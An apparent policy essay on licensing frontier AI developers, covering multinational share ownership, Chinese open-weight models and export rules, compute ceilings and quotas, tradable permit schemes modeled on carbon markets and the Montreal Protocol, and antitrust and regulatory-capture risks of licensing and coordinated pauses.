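To protect foreign owners, the company could put some data centers abroad, or make its data centers depend on approval from several countries. Suppose nine countries each hold a digital key, and the data centers run only while at least four of them keep sending approval. The data centers would keep running if five countries withheld approval, but would shut down if six did. No single government could halt the company, and the host country would have less to gain from seizing it.

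Bostrom argues that shares would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates that it would be about 0.96 for the government project and may be 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. Ownership through shares would still be extremely unequal, and a poor country that could not afford them would get almost nothing unless a charity or an international fund bought some for it.

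*open global investment comparisons and critique* collects other objections. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, argues that the model rewards founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that it might be wrong to punish people retroactively for acting within the existing system, and that governments could still raise taxes on very large gains. Critics also point out that China limits foreign investment and its government has great control over companies. Bostrom accepts that this makes a Chinese version less likely, but not less desirable.

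A more basic problem is that owning shares in a company doesn't guarantee the use of its product. Bostrom notes that the United States cut Britain off from nuclear technology in 1946, although the two had developed it together and had agreed to keep cooperating. He takes this as evidence that owning property is safer than relying on a treaty, since the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, even from foreigners. But a foreign shareholder could keep every share and still lose access to the model, just as Anthropic's foreign customers lost access in June.

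Shares can also lose value quickly. In November 2026, after the head of Nvidia resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, major technology companies together lost nearly $1 trillion in value in one day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

Shares in AI companies could compensate Europe or the Gulf for getting no license. Bostrom hopes that rival countries with a stake in one another's companies would race a little less, but he doesn't expect them to give up their own projects. Shares are a poor substitute for licensing itself, because shareholders usually profit when a company moves faster and have no particular reason to make it safer than its competitors.

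### Chinese developers a few months behind

According to the Economist editorial, the leading Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and most are open-weight. The editorial predicts that chip shortages and American efforts to prevent distillation will hold Chinese developers back for a year at most.

A license based on training compute might not cover any Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have used 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. Chinese developers often build models in which only a small part is active for any one task, so they need much less compute than their size suggests.

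China's draft export rules, published on 16 October, address this by adding two tests to the compute threshold. A developer would need a license to export the weights or core technology of a model that used 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on a measure such as performance or usage. Four Chinese models had met the parameter threshold. An international regime could use a similar combination, though a developer could design a model to stay just under 2 trillion parameters, and rankings often differ.

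China's draft AI export controls are much weaker than an international license would be, because they cover exports rather than training and leave out technology that is already public. Some online services would also be exempt, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Open-source exports could get automatic licenses, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026).

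Still, the Chinese government seems willing to control its developers. In July it discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026) reports that two agencies have sent officials to the developers to discuss restricting releases of the most advanced models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The government might accept licensing if Chinese officials issued the licenses.

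Computing power is the most obvious thing to offer Chinese developers. China has ordered few of the H200 chips it can buy under license, according to Bessent, and in November the United States restricted China's use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. A license could let a Chinese developer rent better chips in a data center open to inspectors. If the developer broke the rules, the operator could cut off its access the same day, whereas chips it had bought would be hard to take back.

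A license could also protect the developer from American sanctions and keep foreign markets open. Z.ai, for example, already sells through American cloud services.

In return, the developer would have to accept limits on publishing its models. Openness has won Chinese companies trust and users abroad, at some cost in revenue, so they would be unlikely to give it up permanently, but they might accept a delay. The developer could offer a new model only as an online service for six months, then publish the weights if tests with its safeguards removed found no serious danger. A model six months behind the frontier at launch would be about a year behind when anyone could download it. The delay would give governments and companies more time to prepare, but it would not make a dangerous model safe to publish.

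Leaving the Chinese developers out would undermine any cap. If China refused to sign in the imagined case, five developers would be licensed and two would not, and those two could give their models to everyone. The licensed companies would pay for tests and accept delays while losing customers to the free models.

Members could ban unlicensed Chinese models, but China's home market would keep their makers in business, and many American companies use the models. Thorbecke says in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that start-ups and research institutions around the world have turned to them as an alternative to Silicon Valley. Countries that rely on these models would have a strong reason not to join a regime that banned them.

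Including China would also have drawbacks. Better chips would help its developers catch up, and American officials would have to trust Chinese regulators' account of how the chips were used. The two governments' existing agreements don't go nearly that far. Their AI dialogue and incident channel have no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

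## Compute quotas and tradable permits

Governments that could not agree on who should get a license might still agree to limit how much compute licensees use. They would have to decide whether to limit each training run or a licensee's total compute, how to tighten the limit as algorithms improve, and whether one licensee could sell its quota to another.

### Thresholds, ceilings and quotas

Suppose a licensee has 100,000 H100 chips, which can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year at 40% utilization. A law could use any of these rules:

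| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP per run | Extra duties, such as testing, for any larger run | Runs of any size, if the licensee meets the duties |
| Ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per run | No larger runs at all | Any number of smaller runs, all experiments, and the use of finished models |
| Quota of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year | A limit on the licensee's total for the uses covered | How the licensee divides the quota, and any use not covered |

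A ceiling on the size of each training run would still let the licensee train a dozen models a year at the maximum size and keep the best one. A quota would limit total compute, but the licensee could use all of it on one run five times larger than the ceiling would allow. A regime meant to address both very large models and the overall pace of research would need both rules.

The effect of a quota depends heavily on which uses of compute it covers. A quota that covers only the final training run of each model leaves out both the running of finished models and the experiments in which developers find better algorithms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a widely used model can eventually consume several orders of magnitude more compute in use than in training. A model can also become more capable without further training by working longer on a problem, and *Hardware-Level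 Governance of AI Compute* finds that current thresholds miss this.

Covering all compute would close these gaps, but customers would then compete with research for the same quota. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went on something other than paying customers. Anthropic describes its own compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use. If a quota covered only research, inspectors would have to establish what each chip was doing, which is hard because reinforcement learning looks much like running models for customers. Inspectors could just count chip-hours under a quota on all compute, but governments would be limiting their companies' sales as well as their research.

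Ceilings and thresholds should also move in opposite directions over time. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield wants his threshold to rise so that it still affects only a few frontier systems. A ceiling has to fall, because developers learn to build the same model with less compute.

### A treaty with a ceiling

Miotti and Wasil drafted a complete treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Above a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, members would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems. The treaty limits the compute used for each model but sets no quota, so a company could train as many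 models as it liked just below 10²⁴ FLOP.

The ceiling was already well below the frontier when they proposed it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released eight months earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 20 times the ceiling. Because the ban covers possession and use, members would have had to withdraw GPT-4 from sale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposed ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, including a later and higher one from Miotti. Only the upper end of that range leaves much room for licensed frontier development.

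Under the treaty, members would review the moratorium threshold at least once a year in Geneva. An international agency could adjust it, or lift it if there was compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely. The treaty would take effect 60 days after only two countries had ratified it, and any member could leave on six months' notice. It defines a floating-point operation as a 32-bit one, but developers do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading most of the computation in a frontier training run would not count toward the threshold.

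A related plan, *Taking control* (2023), would have the United States and Britain adopt national caps first, followed by a global cap that an international body would enforce. This approach could start sooner, but the first countries to act would hold back their own companies while other countries caught up.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds a limit that the earlier treaty lacked. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, so a developer could not greatly improve an old model. The agreement's inspectors would also monitor medium-sized runs and have the resulting models tested. If those models were more capable than expected, the inspectors would know that algorithms had improved and could lower the limits.

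### How fast a fixed ceiling loosens

Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer at the ceiling could build a model that would take 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, it could build one that would take 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, MIRI, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly efficiency gain that range from 3 to 60 times.

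| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁷ FLOP is worth after two years | Ceiling needed by then to offset the gain | How often the ceiling must halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Every 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | Every 4.6 months |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10³⁰ | 2.8 × 10²³ | Every 2 months |

The older estimate of one doubling every nine months comes to about 2.5 times a year, just below this range.

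The estimates differ partly because researchers measure progress in different ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks at both how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given capability and how much more capability they get from a given amount of compute. The first measure is the one that matters for a ceiling. The paper estimates it separately for different levels of capability, and a licensing body would care most about the highest level, where there are few models to compare.

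If the licensing body assumed a threefold yearly efficiency gain and the true figure was sixfold, its ceiling would be four times too high after two years. With the figures reversed, the ceiling would be four times too low and would ban harmless models. An annual review like the one in Miotti and Wasil's treaty would also let the ceiling loosen for a year at a time. Monthly cuts of 9% would roughly offset a threefold yearly gain, and monthly cuts of 14% would roughly offset a sixfold one. The body could correct the schedule whenever tests showed it was wrong.

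A lower ceiling is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to track new chips and monitor known data centers even if the limit falls a long way, but not to find every hidden site. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips. Those chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. At a sixfold yearly gain, a ceiling that started at 10²⁷ would have to fall below that level in slightly under two years. After that, a forbidden training run could fit in a data center that satellites might miss. At a threefold gain, the ceiling would reach that level in about three years, and at a sixtyfold gain, in about ten months.

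Governments could try to slow the erosion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on the compute developers spend on experiments. If that is right, a quota on all compute would slow algorithmic progress, while a ceiling on single runs would not. This is a good reason to prefer a quota, but the model assumes that compute is the bottleneck rather than researchers' time. The model also fails if AI systems can speed up research without much more compute.

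Even then, a quota has a weak effect on the pace of progress. In Gan's model, halving the compute used for capability research slows progress by only about 29%, and halving the pace would take a cut of three-quarters. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months. They might track the leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Restricting research could make sense during a general halt, but it fits badly with licensing, because a license holder would be allowed to work at the frontier but would have to avoid discovering how to do so with less compute.

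Growth in the supply of chips would also put pressure on a fixed quota. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that the world's installed compute doubles every six months. If a licensee's chips grew at that rate, a quota that covered all of them today would cover one-sixteenth of them in two years. The company would have to leave the rest idle and would press its government to raise the quota, at a time when better algorithms would be a reason to lower it.

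### Permits that developers can trade

In a cap-and-trade system, a regulator caps total use, gives out or auctions permits that add up to the cap, and fines anyone who uses more than their permits allow. Companies can sell permits they don't need.

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, would apply this to high-stakes training runs and weight the permits by risk:

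permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Independent evaluations would help set the multiplier, and a developer with better safeguards would get a lower one. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10²⁶ operations, and one permit covers 10²⁴. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 needs 80 permits, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150. At $2 million a permit, the careless developer pays $140 million more, so it would save money if it could lower its multiplier to 0.8 by spending less than that on safeguards.

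Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and penalties that rise with repeated offenses. The penalties would have to be very large. If hiding a run saved a developer $100 million and auditors caught one hidden run in ten, cheating would be profitable unless the fine exceeded $1 billion. Money from permit auctions could help countries that lack auditors and testing laboratories.

The risk multiplier is the best idea in the plan because it gives companies a continuing financial reason to improve their safeguards. But it also means the cap no longer fixes total compute. A thousand permits would allow 10²⁷ operations if every multiplier were 1, and twice as many if every multiplier fell to 0.5. That might be acceptable if the developers had become safer, but evaluators cannot yet measure safety well enough to be sure. Bank regulators had a similar problem with risk weights and eventually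 set a floor. An AI regulator could do the same, or add a second cap on unweighted compute.

Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade plan (2026) has a different purpose. They want to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete. Their cap applies only to inference, the running of finished models for customers, because they think that a cap on development would be harsh and would damage research. Every company above a certain size would get free allowances of electric power each year:

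allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power per operation that the regulator considers efficient. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before. Suppose the benchmark is 1 and two companies each have an output of 100, so each gets 100 allowances. The first company needs only 0.8 allowances per unit of output and can sell 20. The second needs 1.25, so it has to buy 25 more or cut its output to 80.

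To predict how companies would respond, Bornstein and Bedi assume that extra compute improves a model's performance by smaller and smaller amounts. A company chooses its compute, *x*, to maximize

−*x*⁻ᵏ − *ax*

where *a* is the cost of a unit of compute and *k* describes how performance responds to compute. Without a cap, the best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If permits sell for *b*, each unit really costs *a* + *b*, since the company could have sold the permit. The best choice falls to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). For example, if *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, the company uses 7.1 units in place of 10.

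The numerical experiments vary the cost of compute, once with a fixed permit price and once with a price equal to the square root of the cost. Companies use less compute in every case. A company with enough free allowances is also better off than it would be with no cap. In the example where a company uses 7.1 units, it would need an allowance of at least 8.3 and would sell the difference.

That second result holds for some companies but cannot hold for all. Bornstein and Bedi set the permit price in advance and do not check that every seller has a buyer. In a real market, one company's income from permits is another's expense, so in their model the companies as a group cannot gain from a cap. The allocation formula also gives more allowances to companies that produce more, so total energy use could keep growing unless the regulator lowered the benchmark fast enough.

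The restriction to inference is the main weakness for a safety regime. According to the accounts Gan cites, it would leave out at least 73% of one developer's compute spending. It would also make serving customers more expensive, which might even encourage developers to move chips into training more powerful models.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, countries limit the production of both compute and robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that governments would auction freely tradable permits and pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". It points out that a small group would still own the machines. The scenario also has rules on how companies divide their compute among uses.

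The limit in *AI 2040* is generous. It would let production grow fourfold each year, or double every six months, which is the rate *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes for installed compute. The limit would slow production growth only if AI and robots had made much faster growth possible, as they do in the *AI 2040* scenario.

### What carbon markets and the Montreal Protocol show

The European Union's carbon market began in 2005 with too many permits. Governments had issued them before having verified emissions figures for most of the factories and power stations covered. In spring 2006 the first verified figures showed emissions were about 4% below the number of permits, and the price fell from about €30 a ton to less than €15 within weeks. By the end of 2007 the price was close to zero, partly because companies could not keep those permits for the next trading period.

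EU carbon permit prices continued to swing. A recession and a flood of foreign carbon credits left a surplus of about two billion permits by 2013, when the price fell below €5. The EU began automatically withdrawing surplus permits in 2019. The price reached €100 in February 2023, and a year later it was a little over half that.

Christoph reports that emissions covered by the system have fallen by roughly 47%. Much of that would have happened anyway because of the recession and the growth of wind and solar power. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market reduced the EU's carbon dioxide emissions by 3.8% between 2008 and 2016. That is still a useful result, given how cheap the permits were for most of the period.

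An AI regulator would probably make the same mistake and issue too many permits at first. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. If the regulator relied on developers' forecasts of their own needs, developers would have a reason to exaggerate. The regulator would do better to require a year of verified reports before issuing any permits. A surplus would be especially harmful under Christoph's plan, because a bad risk multiplier costs a developer nothing when permits are free.

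Each year, companies responsible for about 99% of the emissions covered by the EU's carbon market comply with its rules. The EU fines companies €100, adjusted for inflation, for each ton they emit without a permit, and they must still hand over the missing permits. The American sulfur dioxide market, which began in 1995, used meters in power station chimneys to record emissions continuously. The power stations' emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 5.1 million in 2010, although cheaper low-sulfur coal and other regulations also contributed. However, Europol estimated that tax fraud involving EU carbon permits cost governments about €5 billion in 2008 and 2009.

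The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better model for a cap that has to keep falling. It limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals, and lowers those limits on a fixed schedule. The original schedule would have halved CFC use by the end of the 1990s. As the science improved, members tightened it until rich countries had to stop almost all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Once the treaty covers a chemical, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich countries and most developing ones can speed up the schedule for everyone, without any country having to ratify the change. Countries may also transfer production allowances to one another if the combined total stays the same.

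All 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol have to report their production and trade every year, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it bans. Developing countries got extra time to comply and money from a common fund. They might want similar help with AI, because quotas based on past use would favor the countries already ahead. Dividing compute as it is divided now would give the United States about five times as much as China, while dividing it by population would give China about four times as much as the United States.

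The Montreal Protocol has also had a serious case of cheating. China had reported that it stopped producing CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 scientists found that global emissions of the gas were about 13,000 tons a year higher than a few years earlier, and a later study traced around half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. The scientists discovered the problem by measuring the air far from the factories, which they could do without anyone's permission. This method would not work for an illegal training run, which releases nothing into the air that would identify it.

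The analogy also has a deeper weakness, because carbon and CFC regulators wanted companies to become more efficient, while more efficient training undermines a compute cap. A company that learns to make refrigerators without CFCs no longer harms the ozone layer, but a developer that learns to train the same model with half the compute has found a way around the cap, and the model is as dangerous as before. Expensive permits would reward developers for this kind of research. A tight quota would also leave them less compute for experiments, so it is hard to say whether it would speed up or slow down the search for better algorithms.

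### When the leader buys the permits

Suppose five licensees each hold 20% of the compute permits. One has a better model, earns more from each chip and can raise more money, so it buys half of each rival's permits. It now has 60%, and the other four have 10% each. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' shares:

before trading: 5 × 0.20² = 0.20

after trading: 0.60² + 4 × 0.10² = 0.40

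The second figure is what a market with two and a half companies of equal size would have. There are still five licensees, and nobody has broken a rule, but four of the five can no longer train a model anywhere near as large as the leader's.

Christoph considers it an advantage that a market sends compute to its highest-value uses. This is mostly true for carbon, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the damage from a unit of AI compute depends heavily on who uses it and how carefully. If trading gave one developer a large lead, that developer might be able to slow down more easily. But states that license several developers have presumably decided not to rely on one, and they would lose most of the benefits of having several.

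Risk multipliers would help a careful rival compete with the leader. If a unit of compute is worth $3 to the leader and $2 to the rival, a leader with a multiplier of 1.5 can pay at most $2 for a permit, while a rival with a multiplier of 0.8 can pay up to $2.50. But the leader can also afford the best safeguards, and if these lowered its multiplier to the rival's level, it would outbid the rival.

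A holding limit is more dependable. If nobody could hold more than 30% of the permits, the leader would have 30% and the others an average of 17.5%, and the concentration index would rise only to about 0.21. The carbon market run by several northeastern American states similarly bars any bidder from buying more than 25% of the permits in an auction. With only five companies, though, the leader could get around a limit fairly easily by paying a rival to run experiments for it or by buying the rival. The limit would therefore have to count affiliates' permits and any compute that one licensee used for another.

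Governments could also forbid trading altogether. This could leave some permits unused, which is the usual objection to a ban. If one of the five licensees used only half its quota, a tenth of the total would go unused. That would be a real loss for a factory that needed the permits, but safety does not require developers to use all the compute they are allowed. A ban would also matter less between countries than within them, because neither the United States nor China would be likely to let its companies sell compute permits to the other's.

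Non-tradable quotas are a better choice than tradable permits for a regime that wants to keep several developers at the frontier. They would still need rules on mergers and shared experiments. If too much quota went unused, the licensing body could take it back and auction it for a year at a time, with a limit on how much any one developer could hold. The auction would raise very little if governments had issued more quota than developers could use, as the EU did with its carbon permits in 2005.

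## Barriers to entry and collusion among license holders

Licensing could help license holders keep newcomers out or stop competing with one another. These risks involve three different harms, which critics often treat as one problem. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that makes it harder for a newcomer to start competing. Regulatory capture happens when the companies a regulator oversees come to steer its decisions. A cartel is a group of rivals that jointly restrict output or raise prices.

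A license can cause any one of these harms without the others:

- An honest licensing body requires tests that cost $100 million a year. Five licensees can afford them and compete fiercely, but a start-up can't, so there is a barrier to entry.
- Licenses cost almost nothing and anyone competent can get one. But the examiners hope to work for the big developers someday, and they adopt only tests that those developers already pass. The market is competitive, but the regulator is captured and the standard is too weak.
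- Licenses are cheap and the examiners are independent. But the licensees use a safety meeting to agree to hold back their next models for six months, so that they can keep charging for the old ones. They are a cartel, and newcomers can't undercut them in time if training a rival model takes longer than that.

### How a license could help a cartel

Economists' case against licensing starts with the fixed cost of compliance. If tests cost $100 million a year, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.25% of it on them, while a company with $200 million would spend half. This matters less at the AI frontier than in most industries, because training costs already exclude most newcomers. Anderljung and colleagues expected frontier models to require at least hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so their rules would apply to only a handful of rich companies.

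The burden would be heavier for companies a little behind the frontier. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $900 million today would cost $100 million in two years. The $100 million of tests would then cost as much as the training, up from a ninth as much today. Ball warns that a fixed threshold would eventually cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply.

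A cap on the number of licenses would add to license holders' profits by limiting competition. New York City capped its taxi licenses in 1937, and by 2013 some sold for more than $1 million each. Their price fell to around $200,000 by 2018, after Uber and similar services gave passengers an alternative. AI license holders would also have trouble raising prices while customers could use free open-weight models only months behind their own. A cap would therefore be most profitable for them if the regime also controlled open-weight models.

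A cartel also has to detect members who cheat, and regulation can make that easier. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers charged, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose 15% to 20% within a year, according to a 1997 study by Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard, probably because each company could see what its rivals charged. AI licensees would meet to discuss standards, and inspectors would record their compute. If licensees could see one another's records, they could check whether each was limiting its compute as agreed.

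Some AI developers have a financial interest in a rival's success. Microsoft, for example, develops its own models but also owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article from AI Central.

A compute quota would help license holders collude, because regulators would punish any company that expanded beyond it. An ordinary cartel can't ask a court to punish its members for expanding. Suppose each licensee earns $10 billion a year while all of them limit their expansion, and one that expands alone can earn $14 billion. A $5 billion fine for exceeding the quota would reduce that to $9 billion, making expansion unprofitable. A license that only set a safety standard would not have this effect, since each company could expand as much as it liked within the standard.

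Without a cap or a quota, a cartel would be difficult to sustain in frontier AI. The leader changes often, research is secret, and a company that expects its next model to win many new customers has little reason to settle for its present share. Regulatory capture and barriers to entry are therefore more likely problems than collusion.

### What happened in other licensed industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new power reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. Licensing was only one of the reasons, along with slower growth in electricity demand and rising construction costs. But licensing is expensive for newcomers. NuScale, founded in 2007, applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. The company says it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work on the application. In November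 2023, NuScale and its first customer canceled their project after its expected costs rose sharply.

NuScale applied before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A newcomer to AI could not survive a wait that long. But nuclear reviews can be faster. Kairos Power, another newcomer, got a construction permit for a test reactor in December 2023, about two years after it applied.

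Making a license easier to get may not make an industry less concentrated, as credit rating shows. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began recognizing rating agencies whose ratings financial firms could use to meet their capital rules. The SEC started with Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had no formal criteria for admitting others, and recognized only four more over the next 25 years. Mergers brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. Congress set clear criteria in 2006, and there were soon ten recognized agencies, but the original three still issue about 95% of outstanding ratings.

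Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that where competition from Fitch had grown, Moody's and S&P gave more generous credit ratings that were less useful for predicting defaults. Companies choose and pay the agencies that rate them, so a lenient agency can win business. This is evidence against letting AI developers choose among competing certifiers, as they could under Ball's plan, unless the government checks the certifiers closely.

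American trucking came closer to a licensed cartel. From 1935, carriers needed a federal certificate to haul most goods between states, and existing carriers could object to a newcomer's application. A 1948 law let carriers set rates together without breaking antitrust law. Congress opened the industry to newcomers in 1980, after regulators had begun to loosen the rules. The number of licensed carriers more than doubled by 1990, and rates for full truckloads fell by about 25% in real terms between 1977 and 1982. A recession probably explains some of the fall in rates, but so many newcomers could hardly have entered unless the old rules had been keeping them out.

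Professions can capture the boards that license them. In North Carolina, six of the eight members of the state dental board were practicing dentists. When beauticians and others began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them or their suppliers to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by the profession it regulates can violate antitrust law if the state doesn't actively supervise it. Courts might treat an AI standards body run by licensees with similar suspicion.

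An AI regulator would have more discretion than these examples suggest, because what it regulates is less well defined. Carpenter (2024) doubts that an approval process modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's would fit frontier AI, partly because it's hard to say what product the regulator would be approving and how likely that product is to cause harm. A vaguer standard makes it easier for the regulator to favor a company without anyone noticing.

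### The critics of licensing

Altman asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that could license powerful AI systems and revoke the licenses, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts. Microsoft proposed licenses for releasing models and for the data centers that trained them. Critics soon asked why leading companies wanted to be licensed.

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that June in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the rules and that falling costs would soon make the rules impossible to enforce. The cost of training an image-recognition system to the same performance had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, had cost less than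 $1 million to train. In their view, licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry. If thousands of apps relied on one model, a single security flaw could affect them all, and a job applicant whom the model rejected at one company might be rejected everywhere. A few companies would have great influence over which opinions chatbots could express. Licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who knew little about AI.

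The two main claims against licensing, that anyone can ignore a license and that licenses concentrate the market, are in tension, because a license that anyone can ignore won't concentrate the market very much. Both could still be partly true if honest small companies obeyed the law and dishonest ones didn't. The risk of relying on one model is also a reason to license several developers rather than a single joint one.

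In 2026, people within the industry also objected. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) objects to letting a few private companies decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said in September that a small group of companies with aligned commercial interests should not write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, complained that other countries were being left out, comparing Amodei's plan for slowing AI to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

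Critics with quite different politics share a concern about regulatory capture. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry, finds that companies such as Scale AI set or helped set many of the testing standards at the American and British safety institutes.

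Supporters of licensing usually answer that the rules would exempt small developers. This would protect university groups and most start-ups, but not a company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would lose the exemption just as it became a serious rival. Such a company might sell itself to a licensee rather than seek its own license. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulatory capture is an open problem, and they disclosed that some of them worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

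Rasser argues that having no regulator can also give companies too much influence. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June came after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the claim. Amazon sells its own AI models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic. An agency that had to publish its findings would at least make such influence easier to see.

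### When slowing down together is illegal

Suppose four developers agree not to train larger models for six months because they fear losing control of such models. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements, including most deals among rivals to limit output, as illegal per se, which means companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits.

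A pause could fall into that second category. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also good evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement. He compares several ways of organizing a pause, most of them based on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a pause begins when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

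| How developers slow down | Antitrust risk in the United States | Does it bind rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | Low | No |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain | Yes, through the auditor |
| They sign an agreement with one another | High | Yes |
| A law requires them to stop | Very low | Yes |

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected that defense. However, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that AI agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. An agreement to run joint tests, with delays as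 a side effect, would fit his argument better than a plain promise to slow down. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court would likewise probably be much more sympathetic if companies fund safety research together but set their own timetables.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his call to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued all four companies, alleging that an illegal deal had reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Public posts in support of an essay are weak evidence of a deal, but a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused,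 so even a weak case may discourage cooperation.

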